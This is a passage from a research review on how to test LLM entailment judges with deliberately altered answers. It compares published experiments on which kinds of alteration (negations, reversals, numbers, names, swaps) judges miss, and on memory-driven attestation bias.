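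Harmless edits are hard to write well. Wang and colleagues had to replace material in 8 of their 20 cases because the first attempts read unnaturally, and their two validators agreed on what the edits had targeted in only 66% of judgements. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) is more cautious and changes only spelling and punctuation. It keeps the original labels without checking that they still apply to each text, which seems reasonable for such small changes but would be risky for paraphrases.

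Tran (2026) tested whether the small text edits made by the software tool *perturber* were harmless by having a model judge whether the text meant the same before and after each edit. The same-meaning rate was 0.67 for edits intended to preserve meaning and 0.15 for edits intended to change the content. The second group is a negative control, a set of cases where the expected verdict is "different". Without it, a high rate in the first group could have come from a judge that calls everything the same.

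The 0.67 is an average over very different edits. Layout changes scored 1.00, while adding an emotional appeal before the text scored low, as Tran expected. The measurement used only six short texts, though it did uncover two defects in the software. The judge also made at least one doubtful decision when it passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". Somebody should therefore read the harmless edits too.

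### Testing on rephrased texts

An entailment judge will spend its working life on rephrasings, so a test confined to the original passages covers the wrong material. Here are the correct verdicts for three answers to the question of how many people Ruth Calder took across, given the original ferry passage and the two rephrasings of it:

| Answer | Original | Good rephrasing ("forty-three folk") | Bad rephrasing ("dozens of people") |
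|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (unaltered) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| forty-three (harmless edit) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 34 (altered) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why a person has to read each rephrasing before assigning the verdicts. When the rewriting model used by Truong and colleagues replaced "Shanghai" with "China" in the soup story, the passage no longer entailed "Shanghai" as the answer to where the daughter was. A judge would be right to reject that answer, but a tester who had copied the verdict from the original passage would wrongly count the rejection as a false negative. A rewriting error can also make an altered answer correct, as "34" would have been if the model had written "thirty-four folk".

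### Faulty items that look like a faulty judge

Errors in the test items can produce convincing but misleading results about the judge. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a model write wrong answers in Turkish and tested whether three judges could tell them from correct ones. One judge, GLM 5.2, scored 0.64, against 0.96 on an English benchmark. The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training data. When Ballı then had a different model write the wrong answers, GLM scored 1.00, which seemed to show an interaction between the model writing the answers and the judge.

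The real cause was that Ballı had limited the model's output to five tokens (short pieces of text), which was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but cut off the wrong answers after about two words. Of these answers, 81% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12.2% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were fragments, so none was usable as a wrong answer. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM scored 1.00 on the first model's answers too. In a test of entailment judges, the copies alone would have given a perfect judge an FPR of at least 12%.

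Larger samples could not have revealed this, because every new item had the same fault. Ballı found it by reading the answers. If a rule makes the alterations, a program can do part of this checking by comparing the old and new strings. Ballı tested this on 50 sentences in which a rule was supposed to change a number. He deliberately made the rule skip 20 of them, and the comparison caught all 20. But the comparison shows only that the text changed, so it would also pass "Shanghai" and "China", or "43" and "forty-three".

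For model-written items, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything. To have a probability *C* of seeing at least one faulty item when a share *p* are faulty, a tester must read

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

items. With *C* at 99%, this comes to 13 items if 30% are faulty, but 90 if 5% are. Reading 20 will reveal a breakdown like Ballı's. It could easily miss the few bad items that distort a comparison between good judges, so in a test with 77 answers somebody should read all of them.

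### Earlier uses of the method

Controlled alterations are older than language-model judges. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList the same year, which tests language software with both edits that should alter the output and edits that should not. Kryściński and colleagues had already used rules to swap names and numbers and insert negations in sentences, then trained a model called FactCC on the results to detect factual errors in summaries. For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) paid workers to paraphrase a negated statement, change the scope of the negation, or reverse the statement, and collected 14,182 question–answer pairs. The paraphrases served much the same purpose as harmless edits do now.

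### By hand, by rule or by model

| Who makes the alterations | Cost | Variety | Certainty of the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Highest | Wide, within the limits of the person's imagination | High if a second person checks |
| A rule | Almost nothing | Only the changes somebody programmed | A program can confirm that the answer changed, but not that it became wrong |
| A language model | Low | Wide | Low until a person checks |

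Models can alter far more texts than anyone would attempt by hand. Abrishamchian and colleagues produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, propose replacing human annotation entirely with texts that a model has deliberately made worse. They report that this works reliably for ranking evaluation metrics for translation, question answering and summaries. Some bad items may not change a ranking if they affect every candidate alike, but they do distort an estimate of a judge's FPR, because each one counts directly toward the rate.

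Researchers may also be tempted to skip the checking when a set is large. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of subtly false theorems, included a final human check but omitted it for about 7,500 more problems altered for use as training data. A few mislabelled examples may do little harm in training, but they matter much more in a test that has to distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 4%.

A test of entailment judges can be small enough for a person to check every item. A model or a rule can draft 300 altered answers in minutes, and a person can check them in two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. A second person doing the same would catch many of the remaining mistakes, and any item on which the two disagree can be dropped.

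## Which alterations judges miss: negation, reversal, numbers and names

Truong and colleagues report only one rate per judge, so we can't tell whether a judge is worse at catching changed numbers than negations. Several other teams have planted errors of known kinds and counted how many a model caught. An entailment judge gets a passage, a question and one short answer, and none of these teams gave the model quite that. In two of the most detailed experiments, the model had no passage and could recognise an error only if it already knew the facts. That is harder, so the miss rates below are probably well above the FPR of an entailment judge. The differences between kinds of error are more likely to carry over to entailment judges than the rates are, though there are reasons to doubt that they will.

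### Numbers, names and opposite facts

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of these experiments and the only one that reports separate rates for numbers, names and opposite facts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote long answers to 500 prompts and then made them worse in 22 different ways, and graduate students checked the results. The final set has 2,400 altered answers, including 516 with harmless edits.

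GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered versions separately, and the researchers counted an error as missed if the score didn't fall. They tried five prompts, some of which included a scoring guide or told the model which quality to judge. These are the shares of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed:

| Kind of error | Items | Score only | Score and explanation | Scoring guide | Named quality | Named quality and guide |
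|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fact ("will have" to "won't have") | 91 | 57% | 46% | 65% | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong name ("Poland" to "London") | 87 | 67% | 51% | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| Wrong number ("1987" to "1887") | 74 | 70% | 59% | 77% | 76% | 80% |

GPT-4-Turbo missed wrong numbers most often under every prompt, but the gaps are modest. With the score-only prompt, it missed 52 of 74 wrong numbers and 52 of 91 opposite facts. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two kinds were equally hard. The five columns also come from the same altered answers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

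In some of these misses, the model's explanation mentioned the error but the score stayed the same. The prompts with a scoring guide used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. A yes-or-no verdict should make this rarer, but it can still happen, as with the judge that mentioned the change from "often" to "always" and still approved the answer.

The bigger difference from entailment judging is that GPT-4-Turbo had no source text to check. It could catch "1887" only by recalling that the event happened in 1987. Another of the 22 categories is closer to entailment judging. In 83 answers to reasoning problems, Doddapaneni and colleagues changed a number copied from the question, so the judge could see the right number. GPT-4-Turbo missed between 14% and 31% of these errors, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 80% of the wrong numbers in factual answers.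 Some of the improvement may be due to the arithmetic, since a miscopied number can make later steps look odd. But the gap suggests that a judge given the ferry passage would catch "34" far more often than the table implies.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge saw the original answer as a reference, and they counted an error as missed if the altered answer got full marks. GPT-4-Turbo missed 11% of all factual errors, and Llama-3-70B missed only 1%. Llama missed so few because it hardly ever gave full marks to anything, including harmless edits. It gave full marks to 13% of those, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it is the better judge.

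### Whether negations are easier to spot than changed names

In the table above, GPT-4-Turbo usually did slightly better on opposite facts than on wrong names. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap with newer models. They took answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit, and had Gemma 2 27B either negate a claim or replace a term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were plausible and false, discarding more than 40% of the final batch. The finished set has 527 negations and 474 replacements.

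Nine models received a question and an altered answer, without any source text, and had to mark the wrong words. GPT-4o found 66% of the negations and 47% of the replacements. Llama 3.3 70B found 69% of the negations and 13% of the replacements.

The strongest models seem to have done better on negations than on replacements, while most of the smaller ones did about equally badly on both. The paper describes negations as easier for all the models, but four of the nine found slightly fewer negations than replacements. Gemma 3 4B found 36% of negations and 38% of replacements, Gemma 3 12B found 44% and 46%, and the two smallest Llama models found almost nothing of either kind.

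The scoring also favoured negations. A model's marking counted as correct if its overlap with the true error was at least 50% of the text covered by either. For a negation, the true error was the whole sentence, while for a replacement it was just the term. If a model marks an entire 100-character sentence, the marking counts as correct when the error is a negation, but when the error is the eight-character phrase "your RNA", the overlap is 8% and the marking counts as wrong, even though the model picked the right sentence.

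This can't explain the whole gap, because 91% of the wrong markings on replacements didn't overlap the error. The models often marked some other scientific term that looked important. This may still explain part of Llama 3.3 70B's very low score, since its average overlap on replacements was 24%, well above its 13% success rate.

Marking an error is also a different task from rejecting an answer, because a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Wang, Preiß and colleagues did ask the models whether each answer was false, but they report the results for both kinds together. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 71%. Guessing would give about 50%.

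In both experiments, then, changed names were somewhat harder than negations for the stronger models to catch. I don't expect this to hold for an entailment judge. "Your RNA" is hard to catch without a text because the sentence still reads well and only knowledge of biology can refute it. An entailment judge has the text, so a new name may stand out, as "Leeds" would in an answer about the ferry passage. The negation "didn't stay at home" repeats three words that the passage uses about Owen, so a judge that relies on matching words is more likely to accept it.

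### Reversed claims

Two experiments tested reversals, and in both the models caught roughly half of them. Neither result is firm.

*Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, includes a label-flip test in which GPT-4o-mini rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed, while the topic and structure stay the same. Four judges graded the rewritten responses: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse and national security, they gave the right verdict 50% of the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 30% to 70%. On HarmBench, which is about harmful content, the average was 63% and the range was 53% to 80%.

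The paper gives a sample size of ten per test, although HarmBench percentages such as 53.33% fit 15 items better. With ten items, the exact 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for the worst FORTRESS judge and from 35% to 93% for the best, so the sample is too small to distinguish them reliably. The judges gave the expected verdict on only 57.5% of FORTRESS paraphrases, which were meant to leave the verdict unchanged. Some of their apparent failures on reversals may therefore come from doubtful labels or an unclear grading guide. The judges were also deciding whether a response was harmful, which takes more interpretation than checking who ran a ferry.

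The second experiment used reversals that look more like altered answers. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain", and a reversal such as "deteriorations" for "improvements". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. When it handled one to seven papers at a time, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversals.

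Six out of twelve is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. Gemini missed just as many misspellings, such as "efficency", which a reader can spot without understanding the claim. This suggests that it often failed to read or search the papers properly, so the result is little evidence of how well it understands reversed claims.

Its results on larger batches support the same conclusion. Given eight papers at a time, Gemini found 4 of 144 planted errors and invented others, including a "telepathic squirrel". But it had found 15 of 21 in a batch of seven, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Parekh and colleagues supplied the papers as links, and they acknowledge that the model may have failed to retrieve some of them. An entailment judge is given the text and the answer to check in its prompt, so it doesn't have to retrieve documents or search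 a batch of papers for errors.

### Negated questions and negated answers

The most detailed work on negation is by Yoon and colleagues, whose altered questions came up earlier as an example of scope problems. Their main experiment asked a model a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the model got the first one right, the researchers checked whether its second answer was different, and they counted any different answer as a change, even a silly one.

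The eight models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, with Llama 3.1 8B the worst and Gemma 3 27B the best. Two commercial models from 2026 fell in between, GPT-5.6 Luna at 48.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 60.3%. The failures weren't limited to famous facts, since no model changed its answer more than 43% of the time on SynthWorlds, whose questions are about invented people.

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models to see how this happens. When a question contains "not", the model weakens its retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals. It doesn't seem to work out which answer the question excludes and then choose another. If the weakening is too slight, the model still gives the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, one attention head (a component that draws information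 from earlier words) cut its attention to the words behind the answer from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Models also repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make a bigger correction when its first answer was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks.

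None of these percentages is a judge's error rate. A model that is asked "Who did not run the ferry?" has to produce a name while the passage suggests "Ruth Calder". A judge that is asked whether Owen "didn't stay at home" already has the proposed answer and the passage, and only needs to see that they conflict. Yoon and colleagues also put the negation in the question, whereas a tester of entailment judges puts it in the answer.

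The study suggests that a model may judge answers well even if it often mishandles negation when answering questions itself. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its own answer in 52% of the negated questions, but it also judged whether Gemma 3 12B had repeated itself. In a sample labelled by people, it agreed with the human majority in 100 of 102 cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model doesn't need to understand "not" to match "Madrid" with "Madrid".

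Gemma 3 27B is a better check because Truong and colleagues tested it too. It repeated its answer on 37.4% of Yoon's negated questions but accepted only ten of the 77 altered CoQA answers. If about half of the 77 were negations, its false positive rate on negations was at most 26%, which assumes that all ten errors were negations.

The study may still help testers choose what to test. If a strongly supported answer can outweigh a "not" in the question, a judge might accept "didn't stay at home" when the passage plainly says Owen stayed at home. A tester could check for this by comparing negations of facts the passage states outright with negations of facts it only implies.

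Testers should also measure errors on "never" separately from those on "not". "Never" caused most of the scope failures described earlier, and the three human annotators all agreed about scope on only 71% of the "never" questions. Yoon and colleagues think their checking model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read these questions particularly strictly. An error rate measured on answers containing "never" would therefore partly reflect disagreement about what the word means.

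### Changing the text and leaving the claim alone

A rephrasing error changes the text while the answer stays the same, so an experiment that alters the text might seem closer to how entailment judges are used in practice. Shah (2026) ran such an experiment in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, using 190 claims in each of four languages. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, classified the evidence for each claim as supporting, refuting, insufficient or conflicting. Shah then damaged the evidence by deleting sentences at random, deleting the most relevant sentences, swapping in unrelated ones, or editing details in the most relevant ones.

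Misleading edits lowered accuracy the most in every language. In English, Llama's accuracy fell from 80% with intact evidence to 22% with the milder misleading edits and 17% with the heavier ones. Deleting relevant sentences at the milder level lowered it only to 56%. In German, misleading edits lowered Llama's accuracy from 71% to 31% at the milder level and 24% at the heavier level.

Much of this drop may be correct behaviour. Shah counted a verdict as right only if it was "Refuted", even if an edit had changed what the evidence supported. For example, the original ferry passage gives the number as 43, so it refutes the claim that Ruth Calder carried 34 people across the river. If an edit changes "43" to "34", the passage supports the claim, and a model that follows its evidence should judge it supported. Shah's scoring would mark that verdict as an error, but it would be correct for an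 entailment judge.

The figures for deleted sentences are harder to interpret. When Llama still answered "Refuted" after losing relevant evidence, the remaining sentences may have been enough to refute the claim, or it may have relied on information from its training. An entailment judge that relied on its training in this way would pass rewrites that had lost the answer. Shah doesn't separate these cases, or divide the misleading edits into numbers, names and negations.

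### Several errors in one long answer

In the 2025 conference paper *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues at the French institute EURECOM tested whether judges notice an answer getting steadily worse. They took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions and made five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and the next four contained more and more errors. The last version changed 80% of the facts, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a summary by Gatti Pinheiro, one of the researchers.

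A good judge's scores should fall as errors accumulate, so the researchers measured the correlation between the score and the level of damage, where −1 is ideal. Six open models that scored whole answers had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Methods that split the answer into separate claims and checked each one did better, at −0.82 to −0.87.

The study doesn't report results by kind of error, and a correlation can't be converted into an FPR. A judge could rank all five versions perfectly and still give a passing score to the second, which contains the first few errors.

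One published example also shows how a judge might overlook errors in long answers. The question is who the United States won its independence from. In the second version of the answer, the date changes from July 4 to August 5, and in the third, 1776 becomes 1781, but "British rule" becomes "Spanish rule" only in the last. A judge that focused on the part that answers the question would find no error before the last version. This problem matters less for CoQA, whose answers are short. For longer answers, asking the judge about each claim separately seems worth trying.

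### What a pooled false-positive rate hides

A pooled FPR is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of alteration:

pooled FPR = *w*₁ × FPR₁ + *w*₂ × FPR₂ + …

Each weight *w* is the share of test items of that kind. The tester chooses these weights by deciding how many negations, numbers and names to include. In actual use, the weights depend on which mistakes the rewriting model makes. Here is an invented example with two judges:

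| Kind of error | Judge A's FPR | Judge B's FPR | Share of test items | Share of the rewriter's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2% | 8% | 25% | 5% |
| Reversal | 2% | 8% | 25% | 5% |
| Number | 4% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Name | 24% | 8% | 25% | 60% |

Both judges have a pooled FPR of 8% on the test. With this rewriter, which mostly gets names wrong, Judge A would accept 15.8% of the bad rewrites and Judge B would still accept 8%. If 70% of a rewriter's errors were in numbers and 10% were of each other kind, Judge A would be the better choice because it would accept only 5.6%. Researchers who saw only the pooled rate could not tell which judge was better for their rewriter.

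Pooling can also add irrelevant items to a miss rate. In the score-only test, GPT-4-Turbo missed 67% of factual errors overall, but these included 69 answers from which Doddapaneni and colleagues had removed a fact. It missed 94% of those and 63% of the rest. The removals wouldn't count as errors for an entailment judge, because a text that entails "43 people, to Tolby" also entails "43 people".

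### The evidence for each kind

| Alteration | What the experiments found | How far they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | GPT-4o located 66% (*ReFACT*). GPT-4-Turbo missed 46–69% of opposite facts (Doddapaneni and colleagues). | Stronger models mostly did better than on names, but smaller ones mostly didn't. Neither experiment supplied a text. |
| Reversal | Judges were right on 50% and 63% of flipped responses (*Judge Reliability Harness*). Gemini missed 6 of 12 (Parekh and colleagues). | The rates are similar, but the samples are tiny and the tasks differ. |
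| Changed number | GPT-4-Turbo missed 59–80% from memory, and 14–31% when the question contained the number (Doddapaneni and colleagues). | Only one experiment gives a separate rate. |
| Changed name or term | GPT-4o located 47% (*ReFACT*). GPT-4-Turbo missed 51–69% (Doddapaneni and colleagues). | Both suggest that names are at least as hard as negations when there is no text. |
| Mixed edits | Misleading edits changed verdicts most (Shah). Checking claims separately tracked errors better (Gharsallah and colleagues). | Neither reports rates by kind. |
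| Names or dates swapped within a passage | None of these experiments gives a rate. | |

The results conflict most clearly on negation, which looks relatively easy in the experiments on spotting errors and very hard in the one by Yoon and colleagues. But that experiment measured how models answer questions. There is too little evidence on reversals and numbers to reveal a real disagreement.

Judges newer than GPT-4-Turbo still missed planted errors in the 2025 and 2026 experiments, but none of those experiments reported separate results for opposite facts, names and numbers, as the GPT-4-Turbo test did. Of the unreported figures, the rate for swaps matters most, because a judge can't catch a swap just by noticing an unfamiliar word.

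## Swapped answers and what the judge already believes

A swapped answer, such as "Owen Calder" for who ran the ferry, is fluent, names the right type of thing and appears in the passage, so nothing in its wording suggests that it is wrong. Other alterations may leave a clue in the wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from pairs of sentences and asked models whether the first sentence entailed the second. On MNLI, a common test set, the models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose creators tried to remove such clues, they kept only 14% to 29%. Items written too recently for any model to have seen them showed a similar contrast, so the models seem to have relied on wording rather than memorised items. Negation is one of the best-known clues, so a judge may reject "didn't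 stay at home" partly because "not" often goes with a contradiction.

### Matching words and answering from memory

A judge can accept a wrong answer because the answer's words appear in the text, without checking who did what. It may also accept an answer because of what it learned in training, whether or not the text supports it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trace the evidence on word matching to McCoy and colleagues, who found in 2019 that models trained to detect entailment relied heavily on shared words. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence from inside language models by comparing how four of them represent sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer". Unlike people's similarity ratings, the similarity of the models' representations depended on grammatical structure and hardly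 at all on who saved whom. Some attention heads did track the roles, but this information had little influence. The models were small or old, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant, so a modern judge may do much better.

The two weaknesses cause different errors. Suppose a second passage reads "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin followed him", and a careless rewrite changes "Neil Armstrong" to "an astronaut".

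| Text and question | Answer offered | Correct verdict | Judge that matches words | Judge that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry passage: who ran the ferry? | Owen Calder | 0 | 1 | Has nothing to go on |
| Moon passage: who walked first? | Buzz Aldrin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Careless Moon rewrite: who walked first? | Neil Armstrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Background knowledge can legitimately help a judge interpret a text, but in the last row it would replace the text altogether.

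### Attestation bias

The second weakness is attestation bias, the tendency to label a statement as entailed because it is familiar from training. The term comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They started with pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", which entails nothing about politics. Separately, they asked each model whether the second sentence was true.

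GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the statements it judged true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. In a manual check, about 10% of the altered pairs were still entailed, so the measured error rates are somewhat too high. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

Names seem to trigger the memories. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences of each pair, which leaves the entailment intact. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the entailed statements with their original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. Its FNR therefore rose from about 8% to 45% when familiar names appeared in unfamiliar claims. Hiding the names doesn't guarantee that a judge bases its answer on the text. Replacing them with labels such as "location X" weakened the bias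 but made the models more likely to accept a statement because its verb was more common than the one in the premise.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to train the bias away. An entailment graph is a collection of rules such as "if a person was assassinated in a place, that person died there". The researchers extracted rules from news articles and filled them with random names, producing examples like "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", which entails "Steve Jobs died in London". Memory is no help with such an example, so a model has to learn the rule. They trained four models on 11,000 examples, half of them entailed, and measured the bias as

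P(accepts | model considers the statement true) − P(accepts | it does not)

on pairs with random premises, where a perfect judge accepts nothing. The difference fell from 23.1 to 6.0 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and from 19.2 to 8.3 for Llama-3-70B. Asking the models to reason step by step helped less, leaving 13.9 and 16.0 points.

However, a small difference doesn't mean a low FPR, because a judge that accepts everything has a difference of zero. After training, all four models still accepted about 40% or more of the non-entailed statements they considered true. Training reduced the influence of memory but didn't make these models good enough to use as filters.

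*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a method that needs no training, in which the model generates factual variants of an inference and its judgments on them serve as extra evidence about the original. This suits general rules better than passages, where changing the names could require rewriting the whole passage.

### Judges that overrule the reference

These experiments used single sentences and, in McKenna's case, models from 2023 or earlier. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen models on a task closer to entailment judging. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, if the question was who won the goalkeeping award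 at the 2006 World Cup, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge should then accept Lehmann and reject Buffon.

They drew about 3,450 questions from four datasets and made the swaps in several ways:

- **Random:** another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person for another.
- **Plausible:** a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, kept only if none of the thirteen judges thought it was right.
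- **Popularity:** one of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people on Wikipedia, from a list in one of the datasets.
- **Evaluator knowledge:** the judge's own answer to the question, in cases where it disagreed with the original reference.

GPT-4o wrote full-sentence candidates to match each reference, and the researchers checked the items by hand.

Random swaps lowered accuracy the most. On questions from Google searches, the drop ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5 to 37.3 points for GPT-4o. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible swaps usually lowered accuracy less. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points with plausible swaps, compared with 48.7 with random ones. Within a model family, more parameters didn't reliably help.

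The paper describes the drop as substantial for all judges, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The strongest current models may have largely overcome this weakness. But researchers who filter thousands of rewrites often use smaller models, most of which did badly.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that matter differently in an entailment judge. If we treat the reference as the text, accepting a true answer that the reference contradicts is a false positive, and rejecting an answer that matches the reference is a false negative. The table gives these error rates on SciQ with random swaps, converted from the paper's accuracy figures. "Think" marks versions that reason before answering.

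| Judge | FPR, original reference and wrong answer | FPR, swapped reference and true answer | FNR, swapped reference and matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 13% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1% | 4% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 15% | 77% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1% | 9% | 82% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% | 16% | 85% |
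| Qwen-3-4B-think | 3% | 76% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 1% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 15% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 8% | 1% |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the failures are striking. A program that only compared strings would get most of these items right, because the candidate repeats the reference, so word matching can't explain the errors.

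The middle column matters more for filtering rephrasings. When a rewrite loses or changes a fact, the benchmark's answer is usually still true in the world, and a judge that relies on memory will accept it. The first column corresponds to an ordinary test with altered answers, and every judge did better there. Qwen-3-4B-think had an FPR of only 3% on that test but accepted 76% of true answers that the reference contradicted. Reasoning nearly eliminated its false negatives but gave it a much higher false positive rate than the ordinary Qwen-3-4B.

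Random swaps exaggerate the problem, since few rewriters would replace Mowgli's enemy Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. A judge might reasonably treat such a reference as a mistake, despite instructions to follow it. With plausible swaps, the pattern was weaker but remained. Qwen-3-4B-think's FPR rose from 5% to 22%, and GPT-5's from 1% to 4%.

### Evidence that memory is the cause

Three further results suggest that the judges were relying on memory. Accuracy fell more when the swapped-in person was famous than when they were obscure. It also fell more on stable facts than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned well. When the new reference was the judge's own answer, accuracy barely fell.

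This last result is weaker than it seems. If judges always favored their own answers, they should have done worse with the original reference, which conflicted with those answers, than with the new one. They did about equally well with both, perhaps because their beliefs were weak or because the two answers were close, as in the published example of "separationism" and "secularism".

### Instructions and reasoning as remedies

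Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried four remedies on GPT-4o. The simplest, telling it to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge, reduced the accuracy loss in all eight comparisons, for example from 48.7 to 34.1 points on SciQ with random swaps. Adding worked examples of swapped references made little consistent difference.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on every dataset, but with random swaps it increased the loss on SciQ to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge over the reference. Taking a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning gave similar results.

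An instruction to use only the text is easy to add to an entailment judge's prompt, so it seems worth including. But the published comparison doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so it's unclear how much the instruction would help a filter. The prompt used by Truong and colleagues calls every answer "the correct answer", which may make the judge less reliable.

### Newer judges with the source in front of them

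In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave judges whole passages. For each of 300 questions, they had a model change one fact wherever it appeared in the supporting passages. For example, in passages about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, a 48% rise in league attendance became 35%. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and then the same three judged all the answers against the original passages without knowing what had changed. Like good swaps, the wrong answers were fluent and of the right type, but the wrong value usually wasn't in the text the judge saw.

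The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed every check. Selvam and Ghosh define a "positive" as an answer flagged as wrong, so their recall is the share of planted errors caught. The FPR as defined here is 100% minus that recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contained the planted error. The ranges cover answers from the three models.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | FPR |
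|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78–94% | 78–83% | 17–22% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80–90% | 78–86% | 14–22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78–89% | 85–91% | 9–15% |

These rates are high for recent models, but some of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes. A reviewer examined nine and found that in three the answer hadn't really adopted the planted error. All nine came from answers labelled as giving only the false value, of which the judges missed 15%. If a third of those misses were mislabelled, the true rate would be nearer 10%, though nine cases is a small sample. When an answer gave both the true and the false value, the judges missed 33% of the errors. Word matching might explain the higher rate, since part of the answer did match the passage.

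The judges also flagged answers that avoided the planted error, which would count as false negatives here. Of these 209 flags, 176 were on answers that declined to respond or reported conflicting evidence. The reviewer checked 25 of the 209 and found no clear false alarms. Two answers had the wrong label, one was unclear, and the other 22 contained a different error, such as attributing an accounting rule to the wrong body. The judges looked for any error, but the labels recorded only the planted one. An entailment judge that checks one short answer should face less of this ambiguity.

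Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether judges were lenient towards their own model's answers, which is a concern when one model both rewrites and judges. On the same answers, the judge using the model that wrote them caught 0.5 percentage points fewer planted errors than the other two judges, with an interval from 2.7 fewer to 1.7 more.

Memory had little visible effect. The models answering from altered passages gave the original value alone in only 22 of 897 answers. They had instructions to use only the passages, and 72 of the 300 questions were about popular topics. In the judges' task, remembering the correct answer would not have misled them, because the original passages were generally true and the planted errors were false.

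### Famous people and unknown ones

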